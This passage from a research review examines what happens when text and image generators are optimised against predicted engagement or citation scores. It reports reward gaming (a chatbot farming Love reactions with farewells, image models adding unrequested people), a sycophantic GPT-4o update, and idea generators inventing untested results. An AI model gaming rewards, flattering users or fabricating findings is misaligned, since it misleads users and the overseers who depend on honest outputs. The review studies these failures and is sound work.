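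Generating more candidate subject lines raised the predicted score but had no clear effect on users. The best of five ChatGPT lines scored 42% higher on average than a single line. But in a live test, choosing the best of up to five lines showed no promising gain over choosing the best of two. Zeng and colleagues suspect that a technical difference in how they stored the subject lines added noise, so a small benefit remains possible. The score was not a forecast of click-through rate, so the 42% increase did not imply an equal increase in clicks.

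Tests of ads generated without a predictor give some idea of what generation achieves on its own. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) describes search ads that a language model wrote for particular keywords. In a first test with 3,000 keywords, the gains in CTR over generic ads were not statistically significant, and about 10% of the ads did not match the products on the page they led to. A second test, with 10,000 keywords, was run after this mismatch was addressed. The search engine showed the new ads 8% more often on mobile and 12% more often on desktop than template-based ads. CTR stayed about the same, so the extra clicks came from the ads being shown more often.

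Almost all of these results come from companies testing their own systems. A company has less reason to publish a test in which its new generator failed, so the published gains probably overstate what another advertiser should expect.

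## What happens as generators are optimised harder

Most of the field experiments tested a generator at one level of optimisation pressure, which is how strongly its developers select or train it to raise the predicted score. They show that some pressure helped, but not what effect more pressure would have had.

Optimising a generator harder against a popularity predictor can go wrong in two ways. The predictor's score may keep rising while real engagement stalls or falls, because the generator has moved towards content that the predictor misjudges. In this report, "drift" means this growing gap between score and engagement. Alternatively, real engagement may rise as predicted while the content loses something people value, such as accuracy or friendliness. A more accurate predictor reduces drift but does not prevent these side effects, and may worsen them by making the generator better at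 raising engagement.

### A chatbot trained on "Love" reactions

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a reply, and do so for about one reply in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor to estimate a reply's chance of getting a Love, used it to train the chatbot, and tested the new chatbot on real users. They trained the predictor on a million examples and raised the share with a Love to 10%, because the natural rate would have left too few to learn from. On 5,000 later conversations, the predictor scored a reply with a Love above one without 85% of the time.

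They also checked the predictor on whole chatbots. Ten earlier versions answered the same 10,000 prompts, and their average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in Loves they had produced in A/B tests. Even with only ten versions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. None of the ten had been trained directly for Loves, so the check shows how good the predictor was before models were optimised against it.

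For the main experiment, the researchers trained three versions of Llama 3 70B that differed only in how much the Love score counted. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three, each with its own reward model, while the Love score had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The chatbot repeatedly wrote four replies to a prompt and learned from the best one, with a KL penalty to limit how far it moved. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users:

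| Weight on Love | Predicted gain in Loves | Real gain (95% interval) | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 17.6% | 9.7% (0.7% to 18.7%) | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 32.6% | 28% (18.7% to 37.4%) | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The predicted gain is the rise in the average score, from 0.0221 to 0.0260 at the lower weight and 0.0293 at the higher weight. The predictor ranked the three versions correctly, and both predicted gains lie within the intervals for the real gains. The real gain was 55% of the predicted gain at the lower weight and 86% at the higher weight, so there is no sign that the gap between them widened as optimisation pressure rose.

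The comparison is rough. The predictor's training data contained about 100 times as many Loves as real traffic, so its scores do not forecast the live rate. The intervals are probably also too narrow, because they treat every prompt as independent although one user can send many. Still, the comparison is good evidence, of a kind missing for AdLlama, that the score remained valid under moderate training.

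In the same experiment, the chatbot learned to exploit the score. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a Love, because people often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. After training on the score, the chatbot said goodbye more often, although an earlier goodbye doesn't make a conversation satisfying. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and it answered one greeting with "It was nice chatting with you". At the highest weight, it sometimes answered unclear messages with farewells, turn after turn.

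These goodbyes can explain only a little of the 28% gain. Even if each extra "bye" doubled a reply's chance of a Love, the increase from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would raise the Love rate by about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone, since the replies became more positive and used more exclamation marks while their length barely changed. The average score could therefore track real reactions well while the generator exploited a shortcut in a small share of its replies. Counting only Loves would not have revealed the shortcut, which the researchers found by reading conversations.

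The fall in helpfulness is a side effect of optimising for Loves, not an error in predicting them. Han and colleagues describe it as a drop of 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one, but percentages mean little here because only differences between these scores are meaningful. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the helpfulness model's score falls of 0.07 and 0.25 correspond to a predicted chance of about 52% and 56% that the original chatbot's reply would be preferred. The Love predictor was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so training on it did little to reward accuracy.

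### Curves measured with a model as the audience

Three versions are too few to trace how the real outcome changes as pressure rises, and collecting human judgments at dozens of levels is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers, and the researchers trained smaller predictors on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a generator on a small predictor's score and treated the gold model's score as the real outcome.

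They expressed pressure as a distance $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the original. For best-of-n selection, the divergence depends only on the number of candidates:

$$d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

The gold score, measured from the original generator's average, followed one formula for best-of-n selection and another for reinforcement learning, in which training changes the generator itself:

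$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. For best-of-n selection, $\alpha$ is the initial gain per unit of distance, and $\beta$ is how quickly that gain erodes. The real outcome peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-n selection would give these results:

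| Candidates | Distance $d$ | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Picking the best of 10 candidates achieves 72% of the gain from picking the best of 1,000, but increasing the number to 60,000 loses some of that gain. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed it on new results with 60,000.

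Larger predictors and more training pairs both raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, the predictors learned almost nothing. A larger generator gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. The KL penalty, which the developers of AdLlama and the Love chatbot both used, worked like stopping early, in that it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the original generator. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

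These results are four years old and come from GPT-3 models, and the setup was unusually favourable to the predictors. The gold model labelled every pair without noise and was also the final judge, so the labels measured exactly what the predictors were judged on. A popularity predictor learns from clicks or likes, which also reflect topics, accounts and luck. Actual popularity may well rise and then fall in the same way as generators are optimised harder, but these results can't be used to predict where it would peak.

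Training the generator directly on pairs, as Alibaba's CTOP did, does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits generators trained without a separate predictor, when GPT-4 judged their output. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

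How far one can safely push also depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a rule for a simplified model in which the true values of the possible answers are independent and normally distributed. With $M$ comparisons in the training data and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

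$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

While $K$ is smaller than $\log M$, optimising harder can still help. Beyond that point, the amount of data limits the gain, and optimising harder risks fitting the predictor's errors. Extra data helps little because the limit depends on the logarithm of $M$. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. If the rule holds for clicks, doubling the 7 million pairs used to train AdLlama's predictor would raise it by about 2%.

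To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and trained predictors on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For their smallest predictor, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for the square root of $M$. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. The pattern also held when they added random noise that changed a third of the labels. But the judge was again a model, and they selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a generator.

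### Unrequested people and anime

One can often see what an image generator has learned to exploit. The rewards in the following studies measure preference or fit with the prompt, not popularity. The preference rewards were trained on people's choices between pictures, without any data on likes or shares, so results obtained with them are only indirect evidence about popularity predictors.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, trained a reward model on about 800,000 preference pairs and used it to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. As a check, they tracked PickScore, which was not used in the training. Early on, the training reward and PickScore rose together. Later, PickScore stalled or fell while the training reward levelled off or fluctuated. By step 780, the generator was adding people to scenes whose prompts did not mention any, and it drifted towards an anime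 or illustrated style when the prompt did not specify a realistic one.

Like Ding and colleagues' Instagram predictor, the reward model tended to give higher scores to pictures with people in them, which would explain why the generator added people. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, limiting how much the generator could change delayed the problem. They checked the pictures with a separate model, though, and did not ask people whether those made late in optimisation were worse.

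*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compared different rewards on another generator, Janus-Pro. Training on HPS, a human-preference score, led to vivid, over-saturated pictures. Training on a reward for including the requested objects led to simple scenes with the objects in the middle. Each kind of training improved scores related to its own reward and worsened others. Under every reward, the generator also drew duplicated limbs and distorted objects, including a human body with a bear's head.

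The rewards did little to discourage such errors. In a test on 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with visible errors, HPS gave the clean picture the higher score in 108 pairs, hardly better than guessing, and a common aesthetic score did so in only 84. Using several judges protects against a fault only if at least one of them penalises it. Combining HPS with the object reward made training steadier, but the errors remained because neither reward penalised them.

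With an added reward aimed at visible errors, the HPS-trained generator's realism score on a separate benchmark rose from 0.45 to 0.58. Its aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55, so the earlier aesthetic score had apparently depended partly on unrealistic images.

Weak judges may be easier to exploit. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) optimised a generator only for CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt and picked the picture people preferred 60.3% of the time. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while two preference scores, HPS and HP, had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. A fourth score, ICT, had risen by 6.2%. HP and ICT were the two best predictors of human choices in the comparison, with accuracies of 88.5% and 87.6%, yet they moved in opposite directions. Two judges that match human choices on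 ordinary pictures can therefore give conflicting results once a generator has been optimised, and only people can settle which result is right.

CLIP's accuracy of 60.3% is close to that of the click predictors at Meta (57%) and JD.com (58.6%). The Meta and JD.com figures come from harder pairs, which differed in one text or background, so they don't show that the click predictors were as easy to exploit as CLIP. But they also give no reason to expect that a generator could train on these predictors for long without learning to exploit their errors.

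### Safeguards for social media posts

*RLNVR* describes a system for writing posts on the social network Bluesky that is designed to guard against these problems. Its prototype, Walter, collects past posts that link to news articles and gives each one nine points per repost, four per reply and one per like. It then subtracts the account's average over its last five posts with links. This crude correction removes much of the advantage of a large following, but a post that does 20% better than usual still earns 200 extra points on an account that averages 1,000, and only two on an account that averages 10.

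A new post $y$ has no reactions, so Walter compares it with every past post $y'$ and rewards it for resembling a successful one:

$$R(y) = \max_{y'}\,[\,\text{sim}(y, y')\; w(y')\,]$$

Here $\text{sim}$ measures similarity in meaning and $w$ is the past post's success on a scale from 0 to 1. Copying the most successful post in the collection maximises this reward, so the developers added several safeguards, including a KL limit and penalties for repeating the prompt or phrases within a post.

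The developers added some of these measures only after training had gone wrong. In the first run, the generator wrote eight posts for each article and learned from how each post's reward compared with the average of the eight. The posts were varied for about 80 steps, but after step 100 all eight were identical and consisted of little more than the article's title and link. Identical posts earn identical rewards, so none beats the average and the generator has nothing to learn from. The developers then penalised posts that resembled each other too closely and varied the wording of the instructions.

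The combined penalties could then outweigh any reward for a good post, so the generator began to reproduce its own instructions, which was less likely to be penalised than writing something new. The developers cut the penalties by 60% to 75% and recommend keeping the total below half of a typical reward. They also trained the generator for short periods on harder articles to restore variety.

None of this has been tested on a live audience, though a test of real engagement on Bluesky is planned. The reported improvements come from six example prompts. The generator also had only half a billion parameters, and a larger one might not collapse in the same way. The safeguards seem to make the output more varied and less repetitive, but nobody knows whether they make the posts more popular.

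### More engagement at a cost

Side effects would remain even if drift could be eliminated, and they depend heavily on which reaction the developer chooses. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, compared several reactions using 3.1 million replies by BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot, along with what users wrote next. For each reaction they trained a predictor, generated 20 candidate replies and kept the one with the highest score. A language model then checked the chosen replies for controversial and unfriendly content, and crowdworkers compared them with the original chatbot's replies:

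| The predictor favours replies after which the user | Controversial | Unfriendly | Lead over the original with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (original chatbot, no predictor) | 17.0% | 9.0% | – |
| writes back at all | 24.5% | 12.5% | −1.0 points |
| writes at least 20 words | 17.0% | 12.5% | +12.0 |
| writes at least 5 words in a positive tone | 9.5% | 6.0% | +6.5 |
| writes at least 5 words and sounds joyful | 8.5% | 6.0% | +9.5 |

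Favouring replies that keep the conversation going raised the chatbot's share of controversial replies from 17% to 24.5%, and crowdworkers did not like the chatbot any better. Favouring joyful responses halved the share to 8.5%. The percentages are all multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 replies per version. If so, the rise could be due to chance, but the fall probably isn't. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects.

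The study had no live test, so it can't show that the provocative replies would have prolonged conversations. Irvine and colleagues' tests on the Chai app showed that this kind of selection can prolong conversations, but they did not measure hostility. Together the two studies make the trade-off plausible, but neither observed both sides of it in the same users.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for the same trade-off in text that competes for customers, voters and readers. Two small open models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign messages for candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who chose between two versions of each text and explained why. The models then learned from the winning versions, and in one form of the training also from the explanations. GPT-4o checked the results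 for false claims. With the explanations included, the outcomes were:

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained version | False claims before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

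El and Zou's headline result, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 to about 49 in a test of 1,024 articles. The increase is too large to be chance, but on the same task Llama won more often and made fewer false claims. The changes in sales are about four pitches each and could easily be chance. Populist language in campaign messages and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts also became more common for both models, so harm tended to increase overall. But the mixed results for false claims suggest that the side effect depends on the model and the task, and does not follow automatically from competition.

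GPT-4o mini simulated the audience, which affects both columns. It may accept inventions that real readers would reject, or favour a style that would bore them. In the one check with people, participants chose the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the simulated figure. This supports the simulation for sales, where the increase in false claims was tiny. There was no such check for social media, where false claims increased most.

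In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to the company's account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Offline evaluations had looked good, and A/B tests suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company launched the update because of the other results.

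In this case, even a test with a real audience did not reveal the sycophancy, because it measured the same kind of approval that the training had encouraged. OpenAI published no figures for the test, and the update combined several changes, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

An alternative to counting people's reactions is to ask them what they want. In their Twitter study, Milli and colleagues also ranked tweets by users' stated preferences, which reduced anger and hostility towards political opponents but may have reinforced echo chambers. The study ranked tweets that people had already written. A generator trained on either reactions or stated preferences could go further than a ranking can, because it writes new content.

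### How much pressure is moderate

The live evidence largely supports the view that moderate optimisation has usually worked and that the problems come from excess. AdLlama and JD.com's image generator both raised real click-through rates. The lower weight on Love brought more Loves with a small loss of helpfulness, and the worst images appeared late in training.

Real engagement has also been harder to over-optimise than the curves might suggest. Loves were still increasing at the highest weight that Han and colleagues tried. Neither Irvine and colleagues at Chai nor Zeng and colleagues at Nextdoor reported a loss of engagement from choosing among more candidates. Gao and colleagues observed the full rise and fall in experiments that used a model as the audience. With click and reaction predictors, the peak may come later than those curves imply, or companies may stop before reaching it.

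Developers often stop optimising because they are checking something other than the score. AdLlama's developers, for example, relied on a second predictor and human ratings. Without such checks, it is hard to know in advance how much optimisation is moderate. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n selection to achieve the same improvement, so a limit that suits one method may be far too strict or too loose for the other. A low weight does not guarantee moderation either, since goodbyes had almost tripled at a Love weight of 0.1.

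Limiting optimisation pressure also helps less against side effects than against drift. Pang and colleagues only chose among 20 replies that the chatbot could have written anyway, but the choice of target still changed how often its replies were controversial. Lower pressure would have made this change smaller without altering its direction.

For the Love chatbot, Han and colleagues found that trying several weights limited the damage effectively. They also propose, but have not yet tested, counting the Love score only when a reply is already very helpful, instead of adding the two scores. The chatbot could then still say goodbye when a user is leaving, but its score would not rise if it did so in the middle of a conversation.

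## Predicted citations as a judge of generated research ideas

Checking whether a generated research idea attracts citations usually takes years, because someone has to carry out the research, write a paper and wait for other researchers to cite it. Developers can therefore train an idea generator on predicted citations many times before real citations could show that the predictor is wrong. An advertiser that trusts a bad predictor, by contrast, can find out within days, because people either click on the new ads or ignore them.

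Carrying out the ideas can reveal some errors sooner. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some by experts and some by a language model. Review scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts'. According to a summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), reviewers of the proposals had expected the AI ideas to be more effective, rating them 6.00 against 4.83 for the experts' ideas. After the research was done, the AI ideas no longer led, with a rating of 4.13 against 4.78, though this difference is not statistically significant.

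Citation data also leave out many failures. An ad that nobody clicks on still appears in the advertiser's records, but an idea that doesn't work may never become a paper. A predictor trained on papers therefore learns mostly from ideas that worked well enough to publish.

### Predicting which papers researchers will cite

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a predictor called Scientific Judge on pairs of papers from the preprint site arXiv. The papers in each pair came from the same narrow subject category and had similar dates, and the more cited one led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own total. There were 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

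Scientific Judge is a language model that reads the two titles, abstracts and dates, reasons in writing and picks the paper it expects to have more citations. In tests it sees each pair twice, in both orders, and has to be right both times. Independent guesses would succeed 25% of the time, so this is a stricter measure than ordinary pairwise accuracy. The largest Qwen3 version had these results:

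| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the training period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025, after the training period | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Physics papers, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Biology papers from another site | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Peer-review scores instead of citations | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention instead of citations | 78.1% | 86.3% |

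The result for 2025 is the most relevant to new ideas, because a model may remember how well older papers did. When comparing two physics papers from 2010, Scientific Judge's output included the statement that one paper's method "has become a standard tool", which nobody could have known in 2010. Its accuracy still rose from 69.6% to 81.4% on papers from September to December 2025, which it couldn't have remembered because they came out after the underlying model.

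These tests used pairs of papers with large citation gaps. For 2025 papers in physics and computer science, the more cited paper had to lead by at least 32 citations by July 2026, so it was already clearly successful. Transfer to biology is less certain because the improvement amounts to nine of 160 pairs.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, used class labels instead of pairs. They sampled about 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024 and had a language model extract a research goal and an idea from each, leaving out the results. They sorted the papers into five classes by citations per year, with boundaries at about 0.3, 5, 15 and 40. They balanced the sample by class and publication year, which limits how much a model can gain from recognising a paper's period, but they did not balance it by subject.

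The reward model, trained on half of the papers, predicted the correct class 48.0% of the time and was within one class 90.6% of the time. Random guessing would be correct about 20% of the time, and GPT-5 was correct 27.7% of the time without this training.

Much of this accuracy may come from the research topic. A simple word-count model reached 34.5% from the research goal alone and 36.2% from the goal and the idea together. The reward model may make better use of the idea, but Kale and colleagues did not train a version on goals alone.

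A generator needs a judge that can compare several ideas for the same goal. Kale and colleagues criticise Tong and colleagues for comparing papers with different goals, because a paper can then win for having a popular topic. But Kale and colleagues' data contain only one idea per goal, so the 48.0% doesn't show how well the reward model compares ideas for the same goal either. Landesberg's results for chatbot answers suggest that it could do much worse at this.

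### From finished papers to bare ideas

An abstract usually reports findings, but a new idea has none. In *IdeaReward*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Scientific Judge on anonymous paper summaries that contained only a title, question, motivation, method and experimental plan. In one test, the two papers in each pair were on very similar topics and came out within three months of each other, but one had at least twice the citation rate of the other. Scientific Judge picked the paper with the higher rate 60.6% of the time, where chance is 50%.

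This was the best result among the 23 existing methods compared, but far below 83%. The missing findings, closer topics and unfamiliar format may each explain part of the drop. Xin and colleagues' own model, trained on such summaries, reached 72.4%, so an idea without results contains useful information about later citations.

Scientific Judge did no better than chance (51.6%) at telling accepted conference papers from rejected ones in this format. Its choices matched those of two experts on only 20% of 50 pairs that set a human idea against an AI one. Xin and colleagues' model, whose training included pairs of human and AI ideas, matched the experts on 98% to 100% of these pairs. This suggests the experts nearly always preferred the human idea and Scientific Judge usually picked the AI one. If so, training a generator on Scientific Judge's score could reinforce whatever made the AI ideas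 less convincing to experts.

### Training generators on predicted citations

Tong and colleagues used a small version of Scientific Judge to train a generator, Scientific Thinker, which reads the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. In each round, it writes eight ideas for one paper, and the judge compares every idea with every other. An idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins, so an idea with five wins gets 0.71. Because all eight ideas start from the same paper, the generator can't raise its rewards by picking a more popular starting point, although it can still choose a fashionable problem.

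Three chatbots (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) then judged the ideas by majority vote. They preferred the larger Scientific Thinker's idea to the untrained model's for 81.5% of 200 papers from the training period and 83.0% of 200 later ones. No human researchers judged the ideas, and nobody carried them out.

The chatbots received the same prompt as the reward model, asking which of two papers had the higher citation count. Tong and colleagues defend this panel by noting that it was right on 84.4% of their pairs of real papers. But those papers had abstracts that described real findings, and some were old enough for the chatbots' training data to reflect how well they had been cited.

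Tong and colleagues also trained a generator on the judgments of the same small model before that model had learned from citations. This generator's ideas won 73.0% and 70.5% of the comparisons, so between 62% and 73% of Scientific Thinker's margin above 50% could be achieved without citation data. The citation data helped, but much of the improvement may come from writing what language models in general rate highly.

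The sample ideas fit this explanation. One winning abstract reports tests on mathematics, programming and scientific problems, although nobody had run them. Gemini 3 Pro chose it partly because it was "better-branded". The losing abstract also invented results.

Kale and colleagues trained their generator first to imitate real ideas and then to raise the predicted citation class. They used different papers for the generator and the reward model, so that the generator could not benefit from papers the reward model had memorised. For the evaluation, three OpenAI models read a research goal, the real paper's idea, its citation class and the generated idea. They then decided whether the generated idea was at least comparable in expected impact. On 7,472 goals, the share of generated ideas that passed was:

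| Evaluator | Untrained | After imitation | After training on predicted citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| Majority vote | 30.7% | 26.6% | 51.7% |

This evaluation is partly independent of the training. The three evaluators come from a different company than the reward model's base model and were not trained on its citation labels. Scores from all three improved by a large margin. This setup avoids the most direct form of circular evaluation, in which the reward model scores the generator it was used to train.

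However, the evaluation has citation data only for the real paper, and those data don't show how many citations the generated idea would attract. The evaluators may also be poor at predicting citations, since GPT-4o chose the right class for only 23.9% of papers in the earlier test. Its approval shows that the ideas became more convincing to a chatbot, which could happen even if they would attract no more citations. The evaluators also disagree too much for the 51.7% to mean that about half of the ideas match real papers in impact.

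Kale and colleagues also report a score that gives each success one to five points, depending on the real paper's citation class. These scores don't fit their formula. With 3,860 successes, the average must be at least about 0.93 points per goal, but they report 0.763. The plain percentages are therefore a safer guide.

Invented results appear here as well. The trained generator's output described one idea, a method for detecting faked faces, as achieving state-of-the-art performance on two datasets, although the prompt had forbidden such claims and nobody had tested the idea.

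### Rewriting ideas in neutral words

One remedy is to remove promotional language from an idea before scoring it. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite every generated idea in plain, restrained terms without changing its scientific content. The rewriter removes words such as "revolutionary" and any certainty that the text doesn't support. The reward model scores only the rewritten version, so confident wording should not increase the generator's reward.

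A separate quality judge reads the original idea and subtracts points for problems with novelty, feasibility, significance or coherence, and for presenting expected outcomes as findings. The system also penalises excessive length and the wrong format.

Gu and colleagues tested the parts of this system by removing them one at a time. GPT-5.6 Terra, the model whose preferences the generator was learning, compared the resulting ideas with those of the full system on 76 research requests:

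| Removed part | Full system preferred |
|---|---|
| Neutral rewriting | 45 of 76 (59.2%) |
| Learned preference score | 51 of 76 (67.1%) |
| Quality judge | 69 of 76 (90.8%) |

The advantage from rewriting could easily be due to chance, since an even contest would produce a split at least this uneven about 14% of the time. The quality judge clearly mattered much more. Rewriting is still a sensible precaution, but it can't remove a preference for fashionable topics, because putting an idea in plain words doesn't change its topic. Gu and colleagues say that further work should check whether the rewriting preserves the content.

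TIGER aims to match one researcher's taste rather than predict popularity. Two PhD students and three language models each rated 2,000 ideas, and TIGER trained a separate reward model on each rater's ratings. The raters' tastes differed considerably. The reward model trained on the first student's ratings ordered 76.6% of that student's held-out pairs correctly, while the one trained on Claude Haiku's ratings ordered 54.4% of them correctly.

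This target is practical because the researcher can judge new ideas immediately. The students preferred their own generator's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 and 17 of 30 pairs. Those results are encouraging, but the samples are too small to rule out chance, and the students' preferences don't show whether other researchers would cite the work.

### What citations reward besides merit

Citation counts measure popularity among researchers. A paper on a crowded subject has more potential citers than an equally good paper on a neglected one. Tong and colleagues' matching reduces this effect, but a category such as machine learning still contains both crowded and neglected subjects. The reasons Scientific Judge outputs for its choices often include the subject's popularity, for example that many people work on reinforcement learning for language models.

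Well-known authors and institutions also attract citations. A small laboratory with the same idea as Google would not have Google's audience. Scientific Judge doesn't receive authors' names, but it can identify a famous product. It correctly predicted that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 would have more citations than a paper on extracting information from documents, and its stated reasons included "brand power".

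Tong and colleagues tested whether such cues explain all of the judge's improvement by using 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same subject category and quarter. Another 245 pairs had especially similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points on these sets, so the judge had learned to do more than recognise prominent researchers and broad subjects. The controls are incomplete because one scientist's papers can have different co-authors and the topics were similar but not identical.

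Citations also reward the work that turns an idea into something useful. Scientific Judge correctly chose Open3D, a software library for 3D data, over a paper with a new method for one task. People cite Open3D largely because they use the software. The idea of writing such a library would have been worth little without the programming, and a second library based on the same idea might attract few users. Clear writing can also increase a paper's citations.

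Still, an idea alone often indicates how well the paper will do. In 200 comparisons checked by Xin and colleagues, people's choice of the best idea matched the papers' later reviews or citations 84.5% of the time. This supports using ideas to predict how real papers will do. It is weaker evidence for AI ideas, because the real papers had all been completed, while an AI idea's weaknesses may appear only when someone tries it.

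### Whether a noisy signal beats none

Both teams acknowledge that citations are imperfect. Kale and colleagues argue that the usual alternatives, such as ratings for novelty and clarity, are easy to collect but don't measure whether anyone later builds on the work. Citations are evidence of that use and are available for millions of papers. Tong and colleagues add that citations combine the judgments of a whole research community, while paid raters are expensive and their ratings reflect only their own preferences.

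*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) offers some support for using real outcomes to judge ideas. Jiang had a language model propose ideas using only literature from before June 2023, then searched 27,589 later papers for close matches. An idea's score depends on the citations and publication venue of its most successful match. Ideas from a system that read relevant papers averaged 0.297, compared with 0.119 for ideas written without reading any. A language model acting as judge rated the two sets almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10.

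This method avoids the wait by matching ideas to work that has already been published, but the generator may have seen some of that work in training. Its training data ran to December 2023, six months past the cutoff. Jiang treats this gap as a safety margin, but it allows leakage. One of the most successful matches was IP-Adapter, an image-generation method published in August 2023, within those six months. The method also gives zero to any idea that nobody has pursued, so it favours ideas close to what researchers were going to do anyway.

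A noisy signal is easiest to justify when researchers use it to screen ideas. If a generator produces 500 ideas and experts have time to read 20, a judge that is right 60% of the time can improve the selection, and the experts can still reject any weak ideas it selects. This assumes that the judge's accuracy carries over to generated ideas, which the 20% agreement with experts puts in doubt.

Training a generator on predicted citations is riskier, because any consistent bias towards crowded subjects or impressive wording influences every idea it writes. If many laboratories trained their generators this way, they could all move towards the same subjects. A noisy signal can then be worse than none, even if it predicts the citations of existing papers quite well.

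Developers can also combine citations with other signals. Xin and colleagues trained their model on peer reviews, citations and artificially constructed comparisons, and it beat Scientific Judge on every test, including the citation-based one. Experts can rate new ideas in hours or days, and carrying out a small sample of the ideas takes months. Neither method measures long-term influence, but both can reveal a judge's errors long before citations accumulate.

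## Checking and correcting the score with a small real audience

A developer who can collect a few hundred real reactions can use them to estimate how far the predicted scores are off on average, and then correct the average score of thousands of items that no audience has seen. This idea has a long history in survey statistics. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) turned it into a general method with valid confidence intervals.

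Write $f(x)$ for the predicted engagement of item $x$ and $Y$ for its real engagement. The developer scores $N$ items from a generator and shows $n$ others to real people. The estimate of the generator's average engagement is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\,[\,Y_j - f(x_j)\,]$$

The first term is the average prediction, and the second is the average error on the tested items. If the predictor overrates everything by four points, the first term is four points too high and the second subtracts four. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the predictor is. Its variance is

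$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n}$$

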